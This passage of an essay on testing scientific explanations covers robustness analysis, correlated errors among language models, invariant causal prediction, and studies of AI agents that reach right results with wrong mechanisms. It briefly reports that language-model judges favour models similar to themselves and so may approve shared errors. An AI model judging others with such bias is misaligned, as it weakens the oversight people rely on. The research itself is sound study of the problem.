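- 0.5 × 0.3⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.154 if it is false.

The agreement now multiplies the odds by only about 5, and the same person ends up 83% sure. One model alone would have made them 75% sure, so the other three have added little.

Even a small chance of copying makes agreement among models much weaker evidence. Four independent models would all endorse a false claim less than 1% of the time, so a 10% chance of copying is enough to account for most cases in which four models agree on a false claim.

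| Models that all agree | Odds multiplied by, if independent | With a 10% chance of copying | With an even chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 81 | 18 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 13 | 4.2 |

In the last two columns, agreement among ten models is weaker evidence than agreement among four, because it is more likely to reflect copying. Each independent model has a 10% chance of missing a true result, so ten of them would all find it only about 35% of the time.

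By the same reasoning, some disagreement can be reassuring. If nine of the ten models return the result and one doesn't, they can't all have copied the same answer, and the odds go up by a factor of about 2,800. That figure assumes, artificially, that the models copy either completely or not at all. Real models overlap in part, so one differing result wouldn't prove that the other nine were independent.

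Calculations like these are Bayesian, meaning they treat confidence as a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Some philosophers have defended robustness analysis with the standard Bayesian argument that varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than repetitive evidence. James Justus criticized this defense in *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness* (2012). The factor of 81 illustrates the problem, because multiplying the threes together requires first showing that the models' errors are unrelated, and models with a common core give little reason to think they are.

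### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach agrees that models and experiments are rarely independent but thinks that critics and defenders of robustness analysis have both looked for the wrong property. His main example is a series of experiments by the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains of *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water under his microscope. After ruling out currents and evaporation, Brown suspected that the motion was peculiar to these unusually large, cylindrical grains, but pollen from other plants moved too. To test whether something in living matter was the cause, he powdered various minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and the dust also moved.

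Brownian motion continued when later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, but it varied with particle size and the liquid's temperature. In 1905 Einstein explained the motion by the movement of the liquid's molecules, and in 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin argued that the experiments made this conclusion unavoidable.

Brown's experiments fail the usual definitions of independence. The simplest definition requires that one result not change the probability of another, but seeing the motion in water makes it more probable that we will see it in alcohol. Wimsatt wanted the different methods to fail independently, but Brown's pollen and mineral experiments both used water, so any misleading effect of the water could have spoiled both. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd proposed that each result should support the hypothesis equally strongly whether or not the others are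 known, but a tenth kind of pollen adds much less support once nine others have moved. Schupbach argues that the series was nevertheless as varied as it needed to be, and that making the experiments less dependent would not obviously have improved it.

On his account, a new result adds support when it rules out an explanation of the earlier results that previous tests had left standing. The favored hypothesis H must explain the new result well, and a rival H′ must be a good explanation of the result's absence. Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis h explains a piece of evidence e with the formula

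[Pr(h | e) − Pr(h | not e)] / [Pr(h | e) + Pr(h | not e)],

where Pr(h | e) is the probability of h given e. The value runs from −1 to 1. For a test to discriminate between H and H′, H must score close to 1 for the new result and H′ close to 1 for its absence, in light of the earlier results. Provided that H and H′ also explained those earlier results to some degree, it follows that the new result is nearly certain if H is true and nearly impossible if H′ is.

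The effect on H is then simple to work out if the hypotheses exclude one another. Let h be the probability of H after the earlier results, c the combined probability of all explanations other than H and H′, and q the probability of the new result if one of those others is right. When the result occurs, H′ drops out and the probability of H rises from h to about

h / (h + cq).

Suppose, using made-up numbers for Brown's case, that after the pollen experiments a physicist assigns a 20% probability to movement within the liquid, 50% to a vital force in living matter and 30% to everything else. If all of these explanations imply that another kind of pollen will move, seeing it move doesn't change the probabilities. Seeing stone dust move does change them, because a vital force can't move it. If the explanations in the remaining 30% also imply that the dust will move, the probability of movement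 within the liquid doubles to 40%. If the dust has only an even chance of moving under those explanations, the probability of movement within the liquid rises to 57%.

The dust experiment was almost identical to the pollen experiment, so the two were far from independent. It still provided more evidence than testing a hundred more kinds of pollen could have. However, when the other remaining explanations all predict the result too, they also become more likely. Their combined probability rises from 30% to 60%, which makes movement within the liquid less likely than the other explanations combined. Ruling out one rival is good evidence for a hypothesis only if few credible rivals remain, and researchers can't design a test against an explanation that no one has thought of.

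Rival explanations can be compatible, since a vital force and movement within the liquid could both exist. Schupbach argues that once one of them accounts for the motion, the motion gives no further reason to believe in the other. While the vital force remained a good explanation, Brown's pollen gave less support to the idea of movement within the liquid than it otherwise would have, and ruling out the vital force restored that support.

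The account can be tested on a case where repeated agreement would have misled biologists. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed a bag-shaped membrane, which biologists named the mesosome. More images made in the same way would have kept showing it, and anyone who counted images would have grown more confident that it was real. A rival explanation was that preparing the sample created the structure. Biologists found that whether mesosomes appeared depended on how they prepared the sample, and concluded that the structure was an artifact. Biologists following Schupbach's rule would have gone directly to varying the preparation, while those advised only to collect varied evidence could have imaged many species of bacteria prepared in the same way.

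Schupbach applies the same reasoning to models, where it achieves less. When the Volterra principle survives a limit on prey numbers, this rules out the explanation that unlimited prey growth produced it in the original model. But that explanation concerns the behavior of the equations, not the change in the Adriatic catch. Schupbach's version of the argument adds the hypothesis that the model accurately represents real predators and prey, which is much of what a skeptic doubts. In Brown's experiment, by contrast, the stone dust could have stayed still whatever anyone believed about liquids. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, also argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the agreement is among models.

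Schupbach's rule also applies to the four models in the calculation, because copying is a rival explanation of their agreement. Adding a fifth model that agrees would slightly lower the factor of 5, but evidence that the models had not copied would raise it to 81. Someone with limited time should therefore find out how the models came to agree before building more.

### Shared errors among AI models

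Language models rarely copy one another's answers directly, but they can still make the same mistakes. Developers train them on overlapping text, mostly with similar architectures. If many published papers repeat a wrong explanation, models from several companies will have learned it. AI agents may also read the same papers while they work, or analyze the same flawed dataset. The fact that two models come from different developers therefore doesn't establish that their errors are independent.

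Researchers have measured this for language models that answer questions, which is a simpler task than explaining a mechanism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they differed in both respects.

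A made-up example shows how shared errors weaken agreement as evidence. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose the same questions tend to be hard for both, so that both fail on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on is then right 91% of the time. That is still better than one model alone, but the share of agreed answers that are wrong rises from about 2% to 9%.

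High accuracy makes the overlap easy to miss, because two models that are usually right will usually agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, and found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A language model reviewing another model's proposed mechanism may therefore approve an error because it would have made the same one. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so their exact figures may not hold for current models.

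Multiple-choice tests also restrict the possible answers, whereas a scientist who asks a model for an explanation lets it propose anything. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 language models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. These metaphors are no more correct than others, so the convergence must come from what the models have in common. If several models propose the same mechanism, some of their agreement could also come from what they have in common, although AI agents that analyze the same dataset sometimes reach different conclusions.

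Agreement among versions of a single system is usually even weaker evidence. Retraining a neural network from a new random starting point can show whether its prediction depended on the original starting point, but it can't rule out an error caused by a gap in the training data, since every copy has the same gap. An AI agent that writes a dozen simulations of a catalyst may build the same mistaken idea about chemistry into all of them.

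Suppose four language models from different companies examine the same reactor data, and each writes that blocked active sites on the catalyst are slowing the reaction. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the explanation was a random error by one model. But all four may have learned from papers that usually give this explanation, or a drifting sensor may have produced a false decline in the data. Asking a fifth model would not rule out either possibility. A chemist could test for a faulty sensor by measuring the reaction with a different type of instrument.

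The chemist could test whether the models were repeating the literature by replacing the chemical names with neutral labels and asking again. If the models still infer blocked sites from the numbers, familiarity with those particular chemicals is a less likely reason for their agreement. A changed answer would be harder to interpret, because the names also give the models legitimate information about how the chemicals behave.

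## Testing a claim under conditions it was not built on

Replacing chemical names with neutral labels can show whether an AI model relied on familiar names, but it doesn't change the measurements behind the model's claim. A tougher test is to work out what the claim implies for conditions not used to produce it, and then measure what happens under those conditions.

### Why a causal relation should hold elsewhere

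A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, imagines an experimenter who picks barometer readings with a random number generator and fixes the needle in place at each one. The readings no longer depend on air pressure, so their link with storms disappears, while the link between air pressure and storms remains.

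Nailing down the needle is an intervention. Woodward defines an intervention on X as a change to X made so that any change in Y comes only through the change in X. A drug trial does not meet this condition if patients learn which group they are in, because hope may contribute to the recovery of those who received the drug. Woodward calls a relation invariant if it still holds under interventions, and he argues that only invariant relations can explain anything.

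Causal relations tend to be invariant because they describe the process that sets the value of the effect, and that process doesn't change when the causes get their values in a different way. The correlation between barometer readings and storms depends on the barometer responding to air pressure, so anything that interferes with the instrument breaks the correlation.

Few causal relations hold everywhere. Woodward allows a relation to be invariant over some range of conditions and fail outside it. The pendulum formula, for example, fails for a ping-pong ball in air. Anyone who proposes a mechanism therefore needs to state the conditions under which it is supposed to hold. A failure under those conditions counts against the claim, but a failure elsewhere may only show where the mechanism stops applying.

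### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical method. The method requires data from at least two sets of conditions, called environments, and looks for predictors whose relation to a quantity Y is the same in every environment.

Suppose that X1 is the setting of a heater, Y is the temperature of a room and X2 is the reading of a poor thermometer, all measured as differences from their averages. The heater warms the room and the room affects the thermometer:

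Y = X1 + noise

X2 = Y + noise

X1 and the two noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 1, so Y has a variance of 2 and X2 has a variance of 3. The best line for predicting Y from X2 has a slope of 2/3, which is their covariance divided by the variance of X2. Its prediction errors have a variance of 2/3, compared with 1 when predicting from X1. On held-out data from the same room, the thermometer would therefore predict the temperature better than the heater setting would, even though the thermometer has no effect on the temperature.

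With a worse thermometer, whose noise has a variance of 4, the variance of X2 rises to 6 and the slope on X2 falls to 1/3. Someone who kept using the old slope would make errors with a variance of 2, which is no better than guessing the average temperature every time. The slope on X1 is still 1, because the new thermometer doesn't change how the heater warms the room.

The method has three steps:

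1. For every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, test whether a single regression fits all the environments, with the same slopes and the same distribution of errors.
2. Discard the sets that fail, and name as causes only the variables that appear in every remaining set.
3. Estimate a range for the size of each effect from the sets that remain.

The table applies the first step to the heater example. "Error" is the variance of the prediction errors. The last column adds a third environment, which uses the original thermometer again and has more varied heater settings, with a variance of 4.

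| Predictors | Original conditions | Worse thermometer | More varied heater settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 2 | error 5 |
| X1 | slope 1, error 1 | slope 1, error 1 | slope 1, error 1 |
| X2 | slope 2/3, error 2/3 | slope 1/3, error 4/3 | slope 5/6, error 5/6 |
| X1 and X2 | slopes 1/2 and 1/2, error 1/2 | slopes 4/5 and 1/5, error 4/5 | slopes 1/2 and 1/2, error 1/2 |

With only the first two environments, the method identifies no cause. X1 passes, but so does the empty set, since the temperature varies by the same amount in both environments, and the two sets have no variable in common. Replacing the thermometer rules it out as a cause but provides no evidence that the heater matters. In the third environment the temperature varies more, so the empty set fails and only X1 is left. Peters and colleagues make the general point that intervening on an effect of Y only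 rules out that effect, while a single intervention on the right cause can sometimes reveal all of Y's causes.

If each test rejects the true set of causes no more than 5% of the time, the method selects a false cause no more than 5% of the time. The true set passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, any variable common to all the passing sets belongs to it. With scarce data, the method usually selects fewer causes, because more wrong sets pass and the passing sets have fewer variables in common. With data from a single environment, it can't identify any causes.

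For the guarantee to hold, the environments may differ in any way that doesn't change how Y depends on its direct causes. Opening a window in one of them would change the temperature directly, and then even the correct set could fail. The main version of the method also assumes that the relations are linear and that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. Researchers can't sort the data into environments by Y or its effects. But they don't need to know what differs between the environments, so the method is useful when nobody controlled the conditions precisely.

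Peters and colleagues applied this test to gene activity in yeast, comparing unaltered cells with cells in which experimenters had disabled various genes. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in the altered cells, so a model that used no other genes to predict it failed the test. Once they took the activity of another gene, YPL273W, into account, they could no longer detect a difference. YPL273W is therefore a candidate cause, unless a model without it also passes.

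An AI agent's explanation is usually a few sentences of prose, which no one can put directly into a regression. But if the explanation describes a real cause, its predictions should still hold when conditions change.

### How AI agents tried to tell muons from electrons

Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested claims written by AI agents in 28 runs. Each agent had access to a Geant4 simulation of a light detector in glacial ice. Geant4 is a program physicists use to simulate particles passing through matter. The question was whether the arrival times of light at a single detector could distinguish electrons from muons, their heavier relatives. Agents could run up to six simulations, each with 50 particles passing 10 to 25 meters from the detector.

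Muons and electrons both produce a flash called Cherenkov light, but with different timing. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the detector receives direct light from only a short stretch of its path. This direct light arrives first, in a burst, followed by scattered light and light from electrons that the muon knocks loose. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds (ns).

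The fraction of photons that arrive within 1 ns of the first one is one measure that distinguishes muons from electrons. At 10 meters, this fraction was about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons in data from three of the runs. The standard deviation of the arrival times is less reliable because it is nearly the same for both particles at 10 meters and larger for muons at 20 and 25 meters.

Eulig wrote four sets of instructions:

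- The open version gave the question and let the agent choose the distances.
- The five-step version fixed the distances at 10, 20 and 25 meters. It required the agent to plan plots, run simulations, refine the plots, write a section on what could be wrong, and only then draw conclusions.
- The guided version explained how to measure the fraction of photons that arrive soon after the first one, with the formula and the physics behind it, but left the agent to find the best time window.
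- The misleading version included a false hint that more of an electron's light arrives early, and asked the agent to compare the early fraction with the standard deviation.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did five runs with each version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did one each. Eulig looked for runs in which the agent's method reproduced its stated result on its own data, but the agent's explanation either contradicted those data or was more general than they supported.

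| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6: right result, wrong explanation | Gemini models: right result, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five-step | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Guided | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

An abstract on the conference's website gives 4 of 8 for the Gemini models. The full paper's count differs, probably because of a run with the open instructions in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reported almost complete separation at 10 meters. Eulig recomputed the result and found separation close to chance, so the full paper treats that run as an ordinary failure.

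The zero for Claude with the five-step instructions is less encouraging than it looks. Three of those five agents chose to count photons, one chose a statistical classifier, and none of these four explained its final choice. All five calculated an early fraction, but four of them tried only windows of 5 ns or longer, which are too wide to isolate the muon's initial burst.

With the guided instructions, which described the right analysis, all five Claude agents found a suitable window and warned that the measure was unreliable at 25 meters, where only about four photons arrive per particle. With the open instructions, none of the five chose a timing measure that worked across the distances.

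### A good separation with the wrong explanation

Three Claude agents with the open instructions independently made the same mistake. They measured early light as the fraction of photons that arrived in the first 20 to 25% of the time between the first photon and the last. At 10 meters this fraction averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that the electron's compact shower produces a sharper initial burst.

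The opposite happens. In the same data, 37% of a muon's photons arrived within 1 ns of the first, compared with 17% of an electron's. The electrons scored higher on the agents' measure because they produced more light. A typical electron registered 114 photons at 10 meters and a typical muon only 14, and with more photons, a few are more likely to arrive very late. A late photon lengthens the total time, so most of the others fall within the first quarter of that time.

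A simplified example shows that brightness alone can do this. Suppose both particles have the same timing. Each photon has a 95% chance of arriving at a random moment in the first 20 ns and a 5% chance of arriving late, at some point in the next 180 ns. With 14 photons, about half the signals have no late photons (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). Those signals last less than 20 ns, and on average their first quarter contains under a third of the photons. With 114 photons, at least one is almost always late (the chance of none is 0.95¹¹⁴ ≈ 0.003). The signal then usually lasts well over 100 ns, so its first quarter covers the entire 20 ns in which most photons arrive.

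At 25 meters, both particles register about four photons and average 0.51, so the difference disappears. In a larger sample of about 500 of each particle, muons were slightly higher, at 0.53 to 0.48. The muons' lead in the first nanosecond doesn't reverse like this, though at 25 meters it is too small to distinguish from chance.

The three agents noticed that their measure weakened with distance and limited their claims accordingly, but their explanation of why it worked was wrong. A physicist who believed that explanation might use the measure on another detector at 10 meters, where it could fail if muons and electrons produced similar amounts of light.

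The other four cases involved the standard deviation. All five Claude agents with the misleading instructions correctly rejected the false hint. One of them then chose the standard deviation, explaining that the muon's long path spreads its light over 10 to 15 ns. But in its own table, the standard deviation at 10 meters was 6.73 ns for muons, barely above the 6.52 ns for electrons. The agent also dismissed the 1-ns fraction as unreliable, although the fraction was higher for muons at all three distances in its data.

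Eulig found a more direct problem with the long-path explanation. Removing the latest 5% of photons cut the average muon's standard deviation at 10 meters from 7.2 to 2.6 ns but hardly changed the 1-ns fraction. Most of the standard deviation therefore came from a few late photons, and removing them should have made little difference if path length caused the spread.

### The regime-shift check and the companion recomputation

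Eulig proposes a check with four steps, which someone other than the agent can carry out:

1. Find the agent's explanation of why its measure separates the two particles.
2. Turn it into a prediction about which particle will score higher in a nearby regime that the agent didn't use when it proposed the measure.
3. Find data for that regime, or run one more simulation.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the explanation before accepting any claim that rests on it.

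In a five-step run, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that electron showers spread out arrival times more for electrons than for muons at every distance. This held at 10 meters, where the standard deviations were 5.68 ns for electrons and 4.73 ns for muons. But at 20 meters the agent's own results were 9.10 ns for electrons and 10.25 ns for muons, the reverse of what its argument predicts, and the order was also reversed at 25 meters. The agent could have checked this itself without another simulation.

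The regime-shift check flagged all four standard-deviation cases but not the three in which agents had used a relative window. Those agents had reported that the difference faded with distance, so they made no false prediction about 25 meters. Eulig used a companion check to catch these cases, reanalyzing the same data with a measure already known to be sound. That measure, the 1-ns fraction, was higher for muons, which contradicts the claim that electrons have the sharper burst.

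The companion check requires already knowing a sound measure, which limits it to replications and well-understood problems. A similar check might sometimes be possible without that knowledge. For example, the claim "Electrons have a sharper initial burst" implies that more of their light arrives in the first instant, and a careful reader could have thought to measure that.

The two checks together flagged all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after classifying the runs, so this doesn't show how many faulty explanations they would catch in new work. Eulig alone classified the runs, and every run used the same simulator. Five runs per version can show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often. The Gemini agents ran in different software from the Claude agents, so differences between them may not come from the models. All three models now have successors.

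The results also suggest that the regime-shift check could raise false alarms. In the run with misleading instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that muons have the larger standard deviation. Its data at 25 meters showed the reverse, and the check flagged the claim. But when Eulig combined data from many runs, muons did have the larger standard deviation at that distance, so the contradiction came from chance variation among 50 particles. At 25 meters, 5 of 26 individual runs showed the wrong order.

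Even the sound measure, the 1-ns fraction, would often fail at 25 meters. It came out in the expected order in every run at 10, 17 and 20 meters, but in only 15 of 26 runs at 25 meters. Anyone using the check should therefore first confirm that there are enough new data to show the predicted difference. Eulig considers one more simulation of the same size enough, but it might not be.

A pass has a different weakness, which Eulig acknowledges. A wrong explanation can make correct predictions in every regime that anyone tests, so the check can reject a mechanism but can't confirm one. (How much confidence a pass deserves depends on which variations the tester chose.)

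### Scoring explanations on withheld conditions

Eulig's check covers one explanation at a time, and someone has to derive the prediction. The October 2026 benchmark by Xie and colleagues works on a larger scale, across 14 scientific fields, because a language model derives the predictions from each AI agent's written explanation.

Each comparison changes one of four things: the factor under study, the surrounding context, what happened earlier, or the stage of the process. For a catalyst, these might be the reactant concentration, the state of the surface, any earlier treatment, and how far the reaction has progressed. Neutral terms replace the original field's vocabulary so that an agent can't simply recall a published explanation.

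The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. All the agents listed worked without the library of scientific instructions that Xie and colleagues offered in other runs.

| Explanation | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mechanism with equations and numbers | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Correct mechanism in words | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2 | 43.8 |
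| Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.2 | 34.0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7 | 28.8 |
| Explanation from a different task | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| Blank | 16.7 | 16.8 |

On hard tasks, the agents in the two Claude Code rows did worse than explanations borrowed from an unrelated task, partly because a missing answer counts as blank. But even if Claude Sonnet 5 had left 29% of the hard tasks unanswered, the highest overall rate for any agent, it would have scored only about 34% on the rest. Another possible explanation is that hard tasks are designed so that simple trends in the visible data are mostly misleading. An agent that turned those trends into a mechanism would be wrong more often than one whose explanation had nothing to do with the data.

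A second score penalizes confident mistakes, and lower is better. Giving equal probability to a rise, a fall and no change would score 1.10. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.93 on easy tasks and 1.39 on hard ones, so on hard tasks its explanations led to worse forecasts than equal probabilities would have, although blank answers again account for some of this. GPT-5.6 Terra, the language model that interpreted the explanations, is from the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol. It may have interpreted Sol's explanations more accurately than the others', which would exaggerate the gap between agents.

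Xie and colleagues also looked for what limited the agents. Access to the library of scientific instructions made little difference. In a smaller test with 40 tasks, giving two agents summaries of how the response varied across the visible conditions raised accuracy by 10 percentage points for both. Asking agents to keep structured notes of their findings raised it by only about 2 points. Because the summaries contained no new data, the improvement suggests that the agents had missed useful patterns in data they already had.

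These withheld conditions are a milder test than Eulig's change of distance, because they are new combinations of values that may each appear in the data the agent was given. An explanation could do well on this test and still fail at a temperature or concentration beyond the range of those data.

### Unseen conditions that don't separate the explanations

More recent models have narrowed the gap with human scientists much more in prediction than in explanation. *EurekaBench* gave AI agents 26 research problems that scientists have only partly solved, each with a simulator or similar tool for running experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 47.4% for predictions on held-out data, close to the 48.8% for mechanisms found by human scientists. Two AI judges then checked whether each mechanism could answer questions such as why ice deforms differently when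 stretched than when compressed. The human mechanisms answered 69.7% of these questions, compared with 42.4% for Claude Fable 5.1's and 29.4% for GPT-6 Astra's.

The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because many of the questions came from insights in their own published work. The humans' mechanisms also took far longer to develop than the four hours each agent had. These advantages don't affect the comparison between the two agents. They predicted equally well, but one agent's mechanisms answered far more of the questions.

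*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split with 11 earlier models. The agents designed experiments in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles or a force that periodically reverses. Each agent then submitted a law, which had to predict the paths of new test particles, and an explanation, which a language model graded against an expert's criteria. The strongest agents passed both tests in only about half of the worlds. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't have the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments.

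An unseen test can miss a wrong mechanism when the right and wrong ones make similar predictions under the chosen conditions. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, one agent studied a world in which drag increased with the 1.6th power of speed. Its analysis favored an exponent of about 1.54, but it submitted the familiar law in which drag is proportional to speed, because that was simpler. The submitted law still passed, with errors of 0.023 on a continuation of the original motion and 0.084 on motion from a new starting point, both below the limit of 0.10.

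A pendulum in the same study produced a similar result. The agent submitted a law in which the restoring force is proportional to the angle, although the world's law was more complicated. The submitted law's errors were below 0.01 in both tests, so the two laws must have made nearly the same predictions over the swings tested.

Researchers with two candidate laws can calculate where the predictions differ before choosing a test. In the first example, increasing the original speed tenfold would make drag about 40 times as strong under the actual law, but only ten times as strong under the law the agent submitted.

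## Testing what a trained model has learned by giving it new tasks

The AI agent in the drag example submitted a formula, so anyone could calculate what it implied at a higher speed. A neural network trained to predict measurements contains no such formula. Its knowledge is spread over millions of numbers, and because of underspecification, two equally accurate networks may have learned different things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed testing such a network by giving it new tasks. Someone who understands why planets move as they do can also work out the force on each one. Changing the task is a preserving variation, because gravity works the same way whichever quantity a researcher asks about.

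### How the inductive bias probe works

Many different functions agree with any small set of data, so a learning system has to favor some of them when it fills in the rest. Its inductive bias is the kinds of function it tends to settle on. A system that has learned a mechanism should favor functions of the quantities in that mechanism. Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. The test applies to foundation models, which developers first train on a large body of data and then adapt to other tasks. It has four steps:

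1. Propose a state, meaning the information that settles what happens next if the mechanism is right. For a planet, this is its mass, the star's mass, and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the answers depend only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new task. Record its predictions for other inputs.
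4. Compare these predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly.

The third step has no single correct answer, because several functions of the state may fit the same small dataset. The probe therefore tests which inputs get similar predictions.

For a finite number of states and yes-or-no answers, it uses two measures. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and let m(x) be the model's prediction after fine-tuning. Then

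respecting state = Pr[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)],

where the probabilities cover random pairs of inputs and random datasets.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line, and each dataset labels every position 0 or 1 at random. The table shows a made-up model's predictions after fine-tuning on each of four datasets.

| Moves | Final position | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
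|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay, stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, stay | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two routes to position 1 get the same prediction in three of the four datasets, and so do the two routes to position 2. The model therefore scores 6/8, or 0.75, for respecting state. Routes to different positions get different predictions in 8 of 16 comparisons, so the model scores 0.5 for distinguishing state. A perfect learner would also average 0.5, because random labels give two positions different answers half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. A model that always answered 0 would score 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing it, so the probe needs both measures.

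Planets have a continuous range of states, so the orbit version measures how far apart two predictions are. If the oracle's predictions for two orbits are close across the datasets, the model's should be too.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It learned to predict the next positions of a star and up to ten planets from their earlier positions, given at regular intervals. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that nothing moves.

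The probe used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose answers were linear functions of the state. The fine-tuned models often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Another experiment tested whether the transformer could predict the gravitational force itself. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on forces from 9,000 systems, plus two force values from each of 1,000 test systems. Someone who knows the law can use those two values to calculate the force at other distances in the same system. For example, if the force on a planet is 4 units at distance 1, it is 1 unit at distance 2, whatever the masses.

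They then applied symbolic regression, which searches through combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions.

| Predictions | Formula found, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Oracle, all five samples | m₁m₂/r² |
| Transformer, sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
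| Transformer, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The evidence doesn't fully support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, the five samples, which they call galaxies, are random draws from one test set, and the predictions all come from one fine-tuned model. A single model can't follow five different laws on random draws from the same systems, so the differences between the laws come at least partly from the symbolic regression.

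The formulas suggest that the search had failed to find anything. No planet in the simulation has more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass. With masses expressed in solar masses, the formula for sample 2 equals 0.5403 for every planet, and the formula for sample 3 runs through a full cycle when the mass of even the heaviest planet changes by 1%. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the transformer's force predictions followed neither Newton's law nor any other short formula that the search could find.

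The oracle's success shows that the search can recover the law from accurate predictions, but not how large the errors can get before the search returns nonsensical laws. Researchers could test this by adding increasing amounts of noise to the true forces and repeating the search.

The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the planet's mass. A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so nobody could infer that mass from the positions. In the force experiment, the two force values from each test system make up for the missing mass. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their paths reflect their masses. This transformer did no better, and the search returned m₁/e^r.

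In a small test, three language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of those times, but the force values weren't labeled as forces. The models had to predict the remaining values for five solar systems. Most of their predictions were poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law from any model's output. Newton's law appeared many times in their training text, so a model that can state a law may still fail to apply it to unlabeled numbers. Newer models might do better.

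### Telling situations apart only when the next move differs

The probe's two scores come from simpler problems with a finite number of states: the walker on a line with up to five positions, and Othello, a two-player game played with pieces on an eight-by-eight board. The networks received only the sequence of moves and learned to predict the next move. Their top predictions were legal at least 99% of the time in both problems.

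The table compares networks trained this way with networks that started fine-tuning from random values. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

| Network | Line: respecting state | Line: distinguishing state | Othello: respecting state | Othello: distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
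| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, random start | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

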